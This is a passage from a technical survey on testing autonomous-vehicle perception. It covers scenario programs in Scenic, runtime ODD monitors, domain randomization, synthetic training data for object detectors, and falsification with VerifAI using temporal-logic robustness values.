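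Torfah's group later added a loop that retrains a monitor on its own errors. Cluitmans's bachelor's thesis, *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (2025), restates the group's definitions and tests a variant. A sequence of observations belongs to the ODD if, for every run of the system that could have produced it, every possible continuation over the next *d* steps meets the specification. The monitor approximates this set from a fixed number of recent observations. In each round, the algorithm trains a monitor, runs new simulations with the monitor switched on, and adds the false alarms and missed dangers to the training data for the next round.

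Cluitmans applied the loop to a car that must not hit a parked car. The monitor's inputs were the distance to the parked car from two corners, how fast each distance was changing, and the steering angle. It had to predict a collision one second ahead, and the car braked whenever the monitor raised an alarm. Each of the 50 rounds added 2,000 simulations. When the cars started in random lanes, collisions fell almost to zero after about 20 rounds, while the share of runs with an alarm stayed roughly constant. When the car had to pull out from behind the parked one, collisions were also rare, but in some of the later rounds the monitor raised an alarm in nearly every run, which prevents collisions only by leaving almost nothing inside the ODD.

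The strict definition encourages such caution because, as Cluitmans notes, it excludes a situation even if only one continuation in a thousand ends badly. *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Torfah, 2025) replaces it with a calculation of risk. The monitor adds up the risks of all runs that could have produced the current observations, weighting each by the probability of the run and the probability that the run would produce those observations. It should raise an alarm if the total exceeds a chosen limit. This makes the distribution over runs part of the definition, so an engineer who doubles the share of rain in the scenario program may move the boundary of the ODD.

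People also need to check learned boundaries. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use decision trees learned from simulated runs to refine the limits for their self-parking car, and two of their published rules conflict. For the same light, fog and sun angle, one rule puts every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if there is little rain. An engineer who reads the rules can spot this conflict and ask for more simulations at those speeds, but it would be much harder to find inside a neural network.

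### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

The skid marks illustrate a general objection to scenario programs, that they vary only what their authors thought of. The taxiing program varied the time, the weather and the aircraft's starting position, but it had no parameter for the state of the runway. The failure came to light only because the simulator's runway happened to have skid marks on it. Running more simulations on a clean runway would not have revealed it.

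ODDs have the same weakness. Kaakai and colleagues use the term *novelty* for data that lie within every stated limit but would lie outside the ODD if it included another parameter. A missing requirement can also make the stated limits too narrow. In their example, an ODD for take-off allows speeds up to Mach 0.4, but its developers discover in operation that heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that.

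Defenders of scenario programs can reply that every test set rests on such assumptions, and that others can at least read many of them in a program. Ten thousand recorded images may also include no drizzle, but a reviewer would have to look through them to find out. In a program, the reviewer can see the gap in the code, ask for a change, and run the same detector on scenes from both versions.

Any combination of values either satisfies an ODD specification or doesn't, so a script can sample 10,000 scenes and report any that fall outside the ODD. It can also divide the ODD into cells, such as "low sun, light rain, narrow street", and list the cells that contain no scenes.

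Neither check can reveal an attribute missing from both the ODD and the program. To find one, engineers depend on people with different experience, failures that the known attributes do not explain, and recordings from the road. *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations* (Saxena, Grundt and colleagues) aims to pick out recorded situations outside a vehicle's present ODD, so that its developers can decide whether to extend the ODD. Once somebody has named the missing attribute, adding it to the program may take a single line if the simulator can show it.

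## Choosing what to randomize: training, testing and debugging a detector

A program that represents an operational design domain must generate only scenes within that domain, but training images can fall outside it as long as training on them produces a detector that works on real photographs. Some of the most useful training images have shown scenes that no real camera could record.

### Domain randomization

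Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to estimate an object's coordinates on a table from one webcam image. The training images all came from a crude, fast renderer. For each image, the simulator added up to ten distractor objects to the table, chose new lights and moved the camera slightly. It also gave every surface a new texture, either a flat colour, a blend of two colours or a chequered pattern. Tobin and colleagues expected that with enough variety in training, an approach called *domain randomization*, a network would work on real images as if they were one more variation of the simulated ones.

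The networks had an average error of about 1.5 centimetres on 480 real photographs of eight geometric shapes, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated images. A robot using two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, often among clutter.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a short formal reason why this can work. Let *x* stand for the relevant properties of a scene, such as the object's position, and *e* for the irrelevant ones, such as its texture. The renderer turns them into an image *o*(*x*, *e*) with the correct answer *y*. If the simulator draws *x* and *e* independently, training minimizes the average loss

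*L* = E<sub>e</sub> E<sub>x</sub> E<sub>y|x,e</sub> [ *l*(*o*(*x*, *e*), *y*) ],

where *l* measures how far the network's output is from *y*. If *y* does not depend on *e*, the network gains nothing by paying attention to *e*. For example, if every cube in the training images were red, a network could find cubes by looking for red, and it would then miss a blue one. Random colours remove this shortcut.

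*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, instead describes the aim as varying the training scenes so widely that the real world falls within the range they cover. Taken literally, that is hard to achieve, because no mixture of flat colours and chequers will reproduce the grain of a wooden table. Under the formal argument, however, the network only has to learn that texture does not matter.

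Tobin and colleagues also removed one kind of variation at a time. Without distractors in training, the average error on photographs that contained distractors rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. With a fixed camera, the error on photographs of a single object rose from 1.3 to 2.0 centimetres. Accuracy also fell sharply when the training set had fewer than 1,000 different combinations of textures and lighting. Adding random noise to the images made almost no difference.

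The method depends on correctly separating relevant properties from irrelevant ones. The background is irrelevant to recognizing a shape on a table, but it provides much of the evidence for a car 80 metres away, which may cover only a few dozen pixels. A grey smudge is probably a car if it is on a road, but not if it is on a roof. A detector can't learn this if the simulator places cars at random over unrelated backgrounds.

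### Structured randomization

A group at NVIDIA ran into this limit when it applied domain randomization to cars in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018). The detector did well on large, clearly visible cars, but the lack of context kept it from finding small ones. Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Domain Randomization*, kept the random colours and lighting but put the cars back on roads. Their generator works in four stages:

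1. It picks one of about 20 types of road, such as a two-lane rural road, with equal chances.
2. It draws settings for the whole scene, including the road's curves, the position of the sun and the camera's angle.
3. It lays out parallel strips for the lanes, pavements and verges, each with random colours and textures.
4. It places objects on suitable strips: vehicles in lanes, pedestrians and cyclists on pavements, houses beside the road.

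If *s* is the type of road, *g* the settings, *c*<sub>i</sub> the strips and *o*<sub>j</sub> the objects, the probability of a scene is

*p*(*s*) · *p*(*g* | *s*) · ∏<sub>i</sub> *p*(*c*<sub>i</sub> | *g*) · ∏<sub>j</sub> *p*(*o*<sub>j</sub> | *c*<sub>i</sub>),

where each object depends on the strip it stands on. Plain domain randomization lacks that last dependence.

Prakash and colleagues trained the same detector on several synthetic datasets and tested it on all 7,500 labelled images in KITTI, a benchmark of real road photographs. The detector's feature extractor had already been trained on real photographs of everyday objects. They measured *average precision* (AP), which summarises precision across the full range of recall as the detector accepts boxes with lower confidence scores. A box counted as correct if its *intersection over union* with the true box (the area they share divided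 by the total area they cover) was at least 0.7. KITTI's harder levels add smaller and more hidden cars.

| Training images | Number | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain randomization | 25,000 | 56.7 | 38.8 | 24.0 |
| *Grand Theft Auto V* screenshots | 200,000 | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Structured randomization | 25,000 | 77.3 | 65.6 | 52.2 |

Johnson-Roberson and colleagues' screenshots look more realistic than the structured images, but the game's roads and buildings never change. Structure also made each image more useful. A thousand structured images gave an AP of 43.7 on the hard level, while 100,000 images randomized without structure gave 25.6.

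On a subset of 1,500 KITTI images, a detector trained on the structured images scored 52.5 on the hard level, against 45.6 for one trained on 70,000 real photographs from another driving dataset. Training on 6,000 KITTI photographs gave 88.8. Much of that lead comes from testing on the same cameras and streets used in training, so it overstates how far synthetic images lag behind real ones in general.

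Removing parts of the generator showed that randomness still mattered. Fixing the colour saturation hurt the detector most. Keeping every car inside a lane made it worse at finding parked cars and cars on side streets. With rural scenes alone, AP on the hard level fell from 52.5 to 46.0, but with urban scenes alone it fell only to 51.9.

### Learned scene distributions

Someone still has to choose the numbers in such a generator, such as the distance between cars. *Meta-Sim* (Kar, Prakash and colleagues, 2019) trains a neural network to adjust these numbers. The paper divides the difference between synthetic and real images into an *appearance gap*, which concerns textures and lighting, and a *content gap*, which concerns which objects are present and where. A dataset modelled on Karlsruhe, where KITTI was recorded, would have a content gap in Tokyo even with perfect rendering.

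Meta-Sim starts with scenes from a simplified version of the structured generator. Its network can change attributes such as the positions and directions of cars, but it cannot add or remove objects. The network first learns to return each scene unchanged. It then learns to shift the attributes so that the rendered images resemble unlabelled real photographs, as measured by a score that compares features of the two sets of images. Finally, Meta-Sim trains a detector on the adjusted scenes, tests it on 100 labelled photographs, and uses the result to adjust the network again.

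On KITTI's moderate level, this raised AP from 63.7 to 66.3. These figures are not comparable with those in the table because Kar and colleagues accepted boxes with an intersection over union of 0.5. The 100 labelled photographs were more useful as ordinary training data. A detector trained on the unadjusted scenes and then fine-tuned on those photographs reached 72.7, and one trained on the adjusted scenes before the same fine-tuning reached 73.9.

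Training also improved the network's score in ways its designers had not intended. When a scene contained too many cars, the network sometimes moved two of them to exactly the same place, so only one appeared in the image. Scenic's rule against intersecting objects would have rejected such a scene. The learned distribution is also harder to inspect than a line such as `Range(10, 20)`.

### From noise to structure in one language

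A scenario program can describe scenes at either extreme or anywhere between them. This line puts a car on any visible part of the road, facing in any direction:

```
new Car on visible road, facing Range(0, 360) deg
```

A small change gives a structured scene, with the car roughly in line with the traffic:

```
new Car on visible road,
    facing Range(-10, 10) deg relative to roadDirection
```

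Fremont and colleagues wrote a much tighter scenario, in which one car partly hides another. With the syntax updated, it looks like this:

```
wiggle = Range(-10, 10)
ego = new Car facing wiggle deg relative to roadDirection
c = new Car visible,
    facing resample(wiggle) deg relative to roadDirection
leftRight = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(1.25, 2.75)
new Car beyond c by (leftRight, Range(4, 10)),
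    facing resample(wiggle) deg relative to roadDirection
```

The specifier `beyond` measures along the ego's line of sight to the first car. The second car is therefore 4 to 10 metres behind the first from the camera's viewpoint, and far enough to one side to be partly visible. The street, the weather and both car models remain random.

An engineer can train one detector on each version and compare them on the same photographs, much as Prakash and colleagues did when they removed parts of their generator. The simulator limits what can vary, so a program for *Grand Theft Auto V* could not reproduce the random textures that were so important in Tobin and colleagues' work.

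### Testing a detector by condition

In a 2019 paper, Fremont and colleagues used Scenic to test, train and debug SqueezeDet, a neural network that detects objects in road images in real time. All the training and test images came from *Grand Theft Auto V*. A predicted box counted as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was above 0.5.

The experiment began with four general programs for scenes with one, two, three or four cars besides the ego. The cars faced within 10 degrees of the traffic direction, and everything else followed the library's defaults. A thousand images from each program formed the training set, and another 50 from each formed a generic test set. Two specialised versions of the programs produced test sets for good conditions (sunny noons) and bad conditions (rainy midnights).

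| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Sunny noon | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Rainy midnight | 72.8% | 92.8% |

On rainy nights, the detector's recall was as high as on the generic set, but it drew more boxes that matched no car. Fremont and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too few rainy nights, because the default weather is more often dry than wet.

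The generic test set contained 500 cars, so chance could move its precision by a point or two. If the other sets were about as large, the ten-point fall on rainy nights is too big to be due to chance, but the 2.6-point lead at sunny noon could be. The programs changed the time and the weather together, so the results do not separate the effect of darkness from that of rain. Two more programs, for dry midnights and rainy noons, would have separated them.

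### Training on overlapping cars

In the second experiment, Fremont and colleagues trained the detector on 5,000 game screenshots from Johnson-Roberson and colleagues. They then replaced 250 of the screenshots (5%) with images from the program for partly hidden cars and trained it again. They repeated this eight times with different random selections of screenshots. The table gives the averages and the spread over the eight runs.

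| Result | Trained on screenshots only | Trained with 5% overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on screenshots | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| Recall on screenshots | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |
| Precision on overlaps | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 68.9 ± 3.2 |
| Recall on overlaps | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |

Each test set had 200 images. Precision on overlapping cars rose by about six points, and the results on the original kind of image did not change. (Recall is lower on the screenshots probably because they can show many cars, while every overlap image shows two.)

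If the spreads are standard deviations, the gain in precision is about two and a half times its standard error, which is fairly convincing, but the gain in recall could be due to chance. The result is clearer for average precision, which rose from 61.7 ± 2.2 to 65.8 ± 1.2 on the overlaps and stayed at about 36 on the screenshots.

Fremont and colleagues also ran a version in which both kinds of image came from Scenic programs. The baseline training set was 1,000 images from the general two-car program, in which cars seldom overlap much. They replaced 10, 20 or 30% of these with images of overlapping cars and tested on 400 images of each kind. This time recall on overlapping cars improved, from 82.1% at baseline to 86.9%, 89.7% and 90.1% respectively, with most of the gain achieved by 20% replacement. Precision changed little, perhaps because it was already about 95%. Results on the general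 two-car images again did not get worse.

In both versions, the same program generated the added training images and the overlap test images. A detector could score higher on that test by learning patterns specific to the program, such as the second car always standing 4 to 10 metres behind the first. A second program, written by someone else to describe hidden cars differently, would have provided a harder test.

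### Debugging one misread image

The third experiment started from the image in which the detector had reported three cars instead of one. The car was close to the camera and seen from behind at a slight angle. Fremont and colleagues wrote nine programs that each kept some features of the scene and varied others, and generated 150 images from each. High precision on a program's images means the false boxes mostly disappeared, which suggests the features it varied had helped cause them.

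| What the program varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and colour | 80.3% |
| 2. Background | 50.5% |
| 3. Small changes to position and direction | 62.8% |
| 4. Position, staying close to the camera | 53.1% |
| 5. Any position, same apparent angle | 58.9% |
| 6. Any position and angle | 67.5% |
| 7. Background, model and colour | 61.3% |
| 8. Position, staying close, same apparent angle | 52.4% |
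| 9. Position, staying close, and model | 58.6% |

Recall was between 98.6% and 100% throughout, so the detector's fault was always extra boxes.

Results from the first three programs suggested that the car's model and colour mattered. In later programs, letting the angle vary as well as the position raised precision from 58.9% to 67.5% (programs 5 and 6), while keeping the car close lowered it from 58.9% to 52.4% (5 and 8). Among close cars, varying the model helped only a little (4 and 9). Fremont and colleagues concluded that the model, viewing angle and closeness to the camera contributed, but that the model mattered little once the car was close.

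Some of these differences are small for samples of 150 images, where chance could account for three or four points. Varying the model and colour gave 80.3% in the original place but 61.3% against other backgrounds, an effect not covered by the comparisons. Changing the background alone did not fix the failure, yet the original background seems to have made most other cars easy to detect. Varying one feature at a time can miss such combined effects.

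Fremont and colleagues then tried to repair the detector. They replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images with new ones, retrained, and tested on 400 generic images.

| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Altered copies of the misread image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Cars close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

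Retraining on images of close cars raised the detector's precision by 4.5 points and lowered its recall by 1.1, so it drew fewer false boxes but missed slightly more cars. The narrower program, which also fixed a shallow viewing angle, helped less, perhaps because the detector overfit to shallow angles.

The altered copies represent ordinary image augmentation, in which software crops, flips and blurs existing images to make new ones. Training on them made the detector worse, but the comparison was lopsided because engineers normally augment a whole training set, whereas this experiment replaced 400 varied images with 400 versions of a single picture. The result is a good reason not to fix a failure by training on copies of it, but it is weak evidence about augmentation in general. Fremont and colleagues also do not report how much the results in this table varied over repeated runs. In their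 overlap experiments, precision varied between runs by half a point to six points, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of the 4.5-point gain.

### Learning rules from failures

Writing nine programs by hand takes time, and an engineer may never think of the feature that matters. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, automated part of the search. They trained SqueezeDet on 10,000 images from the game and then wrote four Scenic programs for difficult situations. For each program, their method works as follows:

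1. It generates 950 images and records the features of each scene, such as the time, the weather, and every car's model, colour, position and direction. It also computes some extra features, such as the distance to the ego.
2. It runs the detector and marks each image as correct or incorrect according to its F1 score, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) for precision *P* and recall *R*. The score has to exceed 0.8. With one car in view, a single extra box gives 0.67, so the image counts as incorrect.
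3. It learns rules that predict the mark from the features. One technique builds a decision tree. The other searches for *anchors*, which are conditions that almost guarantee the same result for scenes resembling a given example.
4. It adds the best rule to the program, which then generates mostly successes or mostly failures.

The first scenario shows a car that juts out over a striped traffic island, 5 to 20 metres from the camera. The detector failed on 34.7% of these images. The best rule for failures required a particular car model, a distance of at most 8.84 metres and a position in one part of the map. In Scenic, the last two conditions become:

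```
require (distance from ego to otherCar) <= 8.84
require otherCar.position.x <= -200.76
```

With the whole rule added, the detector failed on 87.2% of 500 new images. The best rule for successes in effect required the car to be more than about 11 metres away, and it raised the share of images with correct detections from 65.3% to 89.4%. Kim and colleagues found the detector's better performance on distant cars counter-intuitive, but it fits the earlier debugging study, which also traced false boxes to cars close to the camera.

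| Scenario | Correct images, before and after | Incorrect images, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Car across a traffic island | 65.3% → 89.4% | 34.7% → 87.2% |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 72.3% → 82.3% | 27.7% → 44.9% |
| Three cars merging, sun ahead | 61.7% → 79.4% | 38.3% → 83.4% |
| One car cutting in, an oncoming car over the line | 89.6% → 96.2% | 10.4% → 57.3% |

Kim and colleagues also found patterns of activity in one layer of the network that often accompanied correct or incorrect results. They used these patterns to divide the images into finer groups before learning the rules. This generally improved the rules for successes but tended to make the rules for failures worse, since no pattern covered more than 28% of the failures.

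Random scenes have an advantage over recorded ones for this kind of analysis because a program can draw the car model and the weather independently. On real roads, one model may be more common in a rainy city, so a rule about the model might actually reflect the effect of rain. Features in random scenes can still be linked through geometry. In the first scenario, the camera never moved, so a rule about the map's *x* coordinate was largely a rule about distance from the camera.

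Some rules explain more than others. The rule for failures in the fourth scenario specifies the models of three cars and sets limits on the red, green or blue content of two of them. It finds failures far more often than chance, but is little help to an engineer deciding what to fix. The rules for failures also missed most failures in the held-out images. The table shows only the best of four variants of the method in each case. In the fourth scenario, one of the other variants produced no more failures than the original program did.

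The game caused problems of its own. It sometimes put pedestrians in front of the camera, although the program contained none, and the detector often took them for cars. The recorded features did not include these pedestrians, so no rule could refer to them. Kim and colleagues think this is why the anchors did poorly in the second scenario. (Later tools search for failures during generation, guided by a formal specification, instead of analysing a finished batch.)

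### Newer models and real photographs

The SqueezeDet experiments tested one detector on images from one video game, and never on photographs. They show that, within the game, a program can isolate a weakness and a small share of well-chosen images can reduce it. More recent work addresses whether such gains carry over to current models and real cameras. That work uses scene-generating programs other than Scenic, and most of the clearest results come from areas other than driving.

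The most careful study concerns *stereo matching*, in which a network compares images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates how far each point shifts from one image to the other, which gives the point's distance. In *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Zero-Shot Stereo Matching?*, Yan, Raistrick and Deng (2025) changed one setting of a scene generator at a time. For each setting, they generated 5,000 image pairs, trained a network from scratch, and tested it on standard benchmarks without further training.

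Yan and colleagues' best training scenes combined realistically furnished rooms with objects floating at random in mid-air. Trained on the furnished rooms alone, the network got 12.5% of points wrong on Middlebury, an indoor benchmark. Adding 10 to 30 floating objects cut the error to 6.6%. With the floating objects but no furniture, the error was 8.4%. An influential earlier study of synthetic training data had concluded that realism was overrated. These results support its case for random variety but show that realistic arrangement helps too, as Prakash and colleagues had found for cars.

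The best settings also depended on the target dataset. Using only chairs as floating objects lowered the error on Middlebury to 5.3% but raised it from 5.1% to 7.0% on one version of KITTI's street scenes. Random lighting, which was the most important setting in the NVIDIA group's first work on cars, made little difference here. An engineer therefore cannot simply copy a list of things to randomize from one task to another.

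Yan and colleagues used the best settings to generate 150,000 pairs. A network trained on these alone made 28% fewer errors on Middlebury than the same network trained on four widely used synthetic datasets combined. Training on just 500 of the pairs gave a lower error on Middlebury than training on 100,000 pairs from one of the older datasets. *ProcFunc* (2026) describes a simpler room generator, written as a Python program, that borrowed the floating objects. This generator took 0.41 minutes per scene instead of 13 and also produced better training data than several widely used datasets.

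A recent result in object detection is less encouraging. In *Towards Scaling Marine Perception with Synthetic Data*, Ma, Bagoren and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of detector to find sea urchins, using 1,800 rendered images and no real images of the sea bed. Their generator could add haze that thickens with distance, varied terrain, and distractors such as coral and clams. They tested the detectors on 179 underwater photographs containing 718 urchins. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 1.

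| Training images | YOLOv9 | DETR |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no haze, terrain or distractors | 0.000 | 0.036 |
| Synthetic, haze and terrain | 0.148 | 0.404 |
| Synthetic, all three | 0.341 | 0.301 |
| Real photographs | 0.793 | 0.838 |

The choice of what to vary determined whether a detector was useless or worked some of the time. Distractors more than doubled the score of YOLOv9, a convolutional network like SqueezeDet, but lowered that of DETR, which uses the newer transformer design. Both scored far lower than when trained on real images, partly because those images came from the same stretch of sea bed as the test photographs.

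Adding more images did not reliably improve the scores. With ten times as many, YOLOv9 scored 0.327 and DETR 0.180, both lower than before. Ma and colleagues conclude that the scenes need more variety. But DETR had scored 0.409 with five times as many images, and swings that large suggest that chance in training also explains some of the differences in the table.

Together, these results on real photographs support the main lesson of the SqueezeDet experiments, that the choice of scenes can matter more than their number. They do not show that a current driving detector would gain as much from 250 images of overlapping cars as SqueezeDet did, since a detector trained on millions of real photographs may already detect overlapping cars well.

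Real images remain valuable even in small numbers. *SimWorld* (2025) got its best results in open-cast mines by training first on generated images and then on real ones, though it found that the difference between the two still limited the models' performance. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* reports that several studies found large gains from adding a little real data to a synthetic set. One possible reason is that a detector can learn to rely on artefacts in synthetic images, such as unnaturally sharp edges around cars. Real images lack these artefacts, so a detector trained on both has to learn more reliable cues.

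## Searching for scenes that violate a formal specification

Recall counts a missed car 80 metres away in a side street the same as a missed car braking 10 metres ahead, so an automatic search for scenes in which a perception error is dangerous needs a different criterion. Engineers use a *specification*, a precise, checkable statement of what the system must do, and call the search for violations *falsification*.

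### Specifying the system instead of the detector

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) asks what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. Nobody can state in terms of pixels which images contain a person, which is why engineers train networks on examples. A simulator supplies everyone's true position, so an engineer could require every predicted box to match a person in the scene. But the engineer would have to choose how large an error to allow, at what distance and for how many frames, and the right choices depend on how the rest of the vehicle uses the boxes.

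In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) therefore specify what the whole system must do. A rule might require the ego to stay more than 5 metres from every other car at all times. A run violates this rule if the detector misses a car and the ego drives too close to it, but passes if the miss doesn't affect the driving.

In one test, a simulated car (the ego) had to steer round a broken-down car and some traffic cones. A neural network based on SqueezeDet estimated the distance to the cones, and the ego began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The specification set a minimum distance from the cones, so nobody had to define what counted as a correct detection of a cone. The search varied the positions and angles of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the ego's speed and reaction time. It found a scene with an orange car behind the cones in which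 the network failed to detect the cones, so the ego started to change lanes too late and crashed.

The drawback is that a violation does not show which component caused it, and a cautious controller can hide a poor detector. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes instead building specifications from conditions on a network's internal representation of an image, such as "the gripper is holding an object". It describes writing formal specifications over such representations as an open challenge.

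### Robustness values

Most of these specifications use a temporal logic. *Metric temporal logic* (MTL) adds time limits to the "always" and "eventually" of linear temporal logic, so a formula can require something to happen within 10 seconds. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) applies such operators to quantities that vary over time, such as speed. If *d* is the distance to the nearest car, the 5-metre rule is

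always (*d* > 5).

Scenic's temporal requirements look much the same, but they discard the runs that break them, whereas falsification looks for those runs.

A formula is either true or false of a run, which gives a search little to go on. The *robustness value* ρ says how far the run is from violating the formula, and it is negative if the run violates it. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, set out the standard rules for calculating it:

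| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| *f* ≥ 0 | the value of *f* |
| not A | minus the value of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| always A | the smallest value of A over the period |
| eventually A | the largest value of A over the period |

Suppose a simulator records the distance once a second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* (m) | 12 | 9 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 7 |
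| *d* − 5 | 7 | 4 | 1.5 | −0.8 | 2 |

The smallest number in the last row is −0.8, so the run violates the rule by 0.8 metres. A run whose closest approach is 5.3 metres has a value of 0.3, and one that never comes closer than 11 metres has a value of 6. Both of these runs pass, but the search can use their values to identify the first as much closer to failing.

The value depends only on the worst moment, so a car that is too close for a second can score the same as one that is too close for a minute. Evaluating "and" also requires comparing quantities in different units, such as 0.3 metres of clearance with 0.3 metres per second below the speed limit.

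The wording of the rule also affects which scenes count as violations. In *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) measured the 5 metres between the centres of the cars, so two cars driving side by side in lanes 3.5 metres wide would violate the rule without being in danger.

### How VerifAI searches

VerifAI, the toolkit that Dreossi and colleagues introduced, repeats five steps:

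1. A *sampler* chooses values for the parameters under search, and Scenic draws the rest of the scene as usual.
2. The simulator runs the scene with the system under test in control of the ego.
3. A monitor calculates the robustness value from the recorded run.
4. VerifAI saves the parameters and the value. Runs that fail go into an *error table*, which engineers can later search for patterns.
5. The sampler receives the value and uses it, if it can, to choose the next parameters.

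The engineer sets the number of runs and the threshold below which a run counts as a failure. An example in VerifAI's *Basic Usage* uses 0.5, which suits a monitor that returns only true or false. With the 5-metre rule, that threshold would wrongly count a closest approach of 5.3 metres as a failure.

Falsification is a search for the parameters that make ρ as small as possible. VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists two samplers that ignore earlier results. The random sampler draws each point independently, while the Halton sampler follows a fixed sequence that covers the range evenly. For a single parameter between 0 and 1, the sequence can start 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, and 5/8.

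Other samplers use earlier robustness values to choose new parameters. *Cross-entropy* sampling divides each parameter's range into buckets, by default five of equal weight, and gives more weight to buckets that produce failures. If each update multiplied the old weights by 0.9 and gave the remaining 10% to the bucket that produced the failure, one failure would raise that bucket's weight from 20% to 28% and lower each of the others to 18%. *Bayesian optimization* fits a statistical model to the values so far, then tries parameters for which the model predicts a low value or is very uncertain. VerifAI also offers simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the current parameters and accepts worse results less often as the search continues.

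An engineer marks the parameters under search in the scenario program:

```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'
param lightDistance = VerifaiRange(10, 20)
param crossingSpeed = VerifaiRange(5, 12)
param sunAltitude = Range(0, 60)
```

Here cross-entropy sampling (`'ce'`) controls the first two quantities, while Scenic draws the sun's height at random. Without the first line, VerifAI would use the Halton sampler. `VerifaiOptions` lets the sampler choose from a list. An engineer who suspects where the failures lie can start the search from a chosen distribution, for example with `VerifaiParameter.withPrior(Normal(10, 3))`.

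Scenes that break a requirement never reach the simulator, so they have no robustness value. According to Scenic's source code, the sampler receives a value of 1 for them by default. Cross-entropy sampling ignores this value because it is positive, but Bayesian optimization could treat it as the result of a safe run, so the engineer should set a different value.

### Why failure counts are not failure rates

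A sampler that learns from failures changes the distribution that the program defines. Suppose a car fails only if a traffic light changes when the car is more than 19 metres from another car, and those distances make up a tenth of the range above. Random sampling would produce failures about 10% of the time. Cross-entropy sampling might reach 80% for the same car, because it samples that part of the range more often. The share of failures then measures how well the search worked. Estimating how often the system fails requires samples from an unchanged distribution, as in the statistical model checking of *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026).

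Viswanadha and colleagues observed this limit when they compared samplers on seven driving scenarios in CARLA, with 30 minutes of searching for each. They calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure only from the Halton runs, which approximate uniform random sampling.

They also introduced a sampler that balances returning to known failures against trying new areas. It treats each bucket as a slot machine with an unknown payout and picks the bucket with the highest value of

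*Q* = *μ* + √(2 ln *t* / *T*),

where *μ* is the share of runs from the bucket that failed, *T* the number of those runs and *t* the number of runs overall. After 100 runs, a bucket with 20 failures in 50 tries scores 0.40 + 0.43 = 0.83. One with no failures in five tries scores 0 + 1.36, so the sampler tries that one next. This *multi-armed bandit* sampler found slightly fewer failures than cross-entropy sampling but spread them over more of the parameter space. An engineer looking for separate faults may prefer that to hundreds of copies of one failure.

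### A red-light runner and a robot vacuum

Fremont and colleagues used VerifAI to test a driving agent in CARLA that had a planner and a controller but no perception component. The agent approached a junction to turn right, and its light turned green just as a crossing car ran a red light. The program varied the junction, the distance between the cars when the light changed, and the crossing car's speed, which ranged from 5 to 12 metres per second. The agent had to stay more than 5 metres from the crossing car.

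The agent violated the rule in about 21% of 2,000 runs on one map and about 17% of 2,000 runs on another. Fremont and colleagues describe the speed and distance as uniformly random, so these figures can be read as the agent's failure rates on scenes generated by this program. The difference between the maps is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The distance at which the light changed had the most influence. The paper gives the range of this distance as 10 to 20 metres but places most failures between 15 and 25, so one of these must be a mistake. Some junctions were also much harder than others. The hardest had four-lane roads and a turning radius of about 6.5 metres. When Fremont and colleagues tested the agent again at such junctions, both cars often merged into the same lane at once. The agent did not use a detector, so a better one would not have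 prevented these failures.

Vin and colleagues tested the default controller of a robot vacuum cleaner in a furnished room. It had to clean more than a third of the floor within five minutes:

eventually<sub>[0, 300]</sub> (coverage > 1/3).

If the robot has cleaned 30% of the floor when time runs out, the robustness value is 0.30 − 0.33, or about −0.03. The program placed a dining table with chairs tucked under it, a chair lying on its side, and a sofa and coffee table with gaps about as wide as the robot. Vin and colleagues ran it 25 times with each of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 toys on the floor. The average robustness value fell as the number of toys rose. With 16 toys, the robot failed in 11 of 25 runs (44%), so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 63%.

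### The aircraft that followed a camera

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, by researchers from Boeing and two University of California campuses, focuses on perception. It studies Boeing's TaxiNet, a neural network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and its angle to it. A hand-written controller uses both estimates to steer.

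Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many test runs started up to 8 metres away, so the researchers gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get there, after which it had to stay for the rest of the 30-second run:

eventually<sub>[0, 10]</sub> always (distance ≤ 1.5).

The robustness value of this formula takes two steps, here with a made-up run:

| Time (s) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
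|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from centreline (m) | 6 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 − distance | −4.5 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
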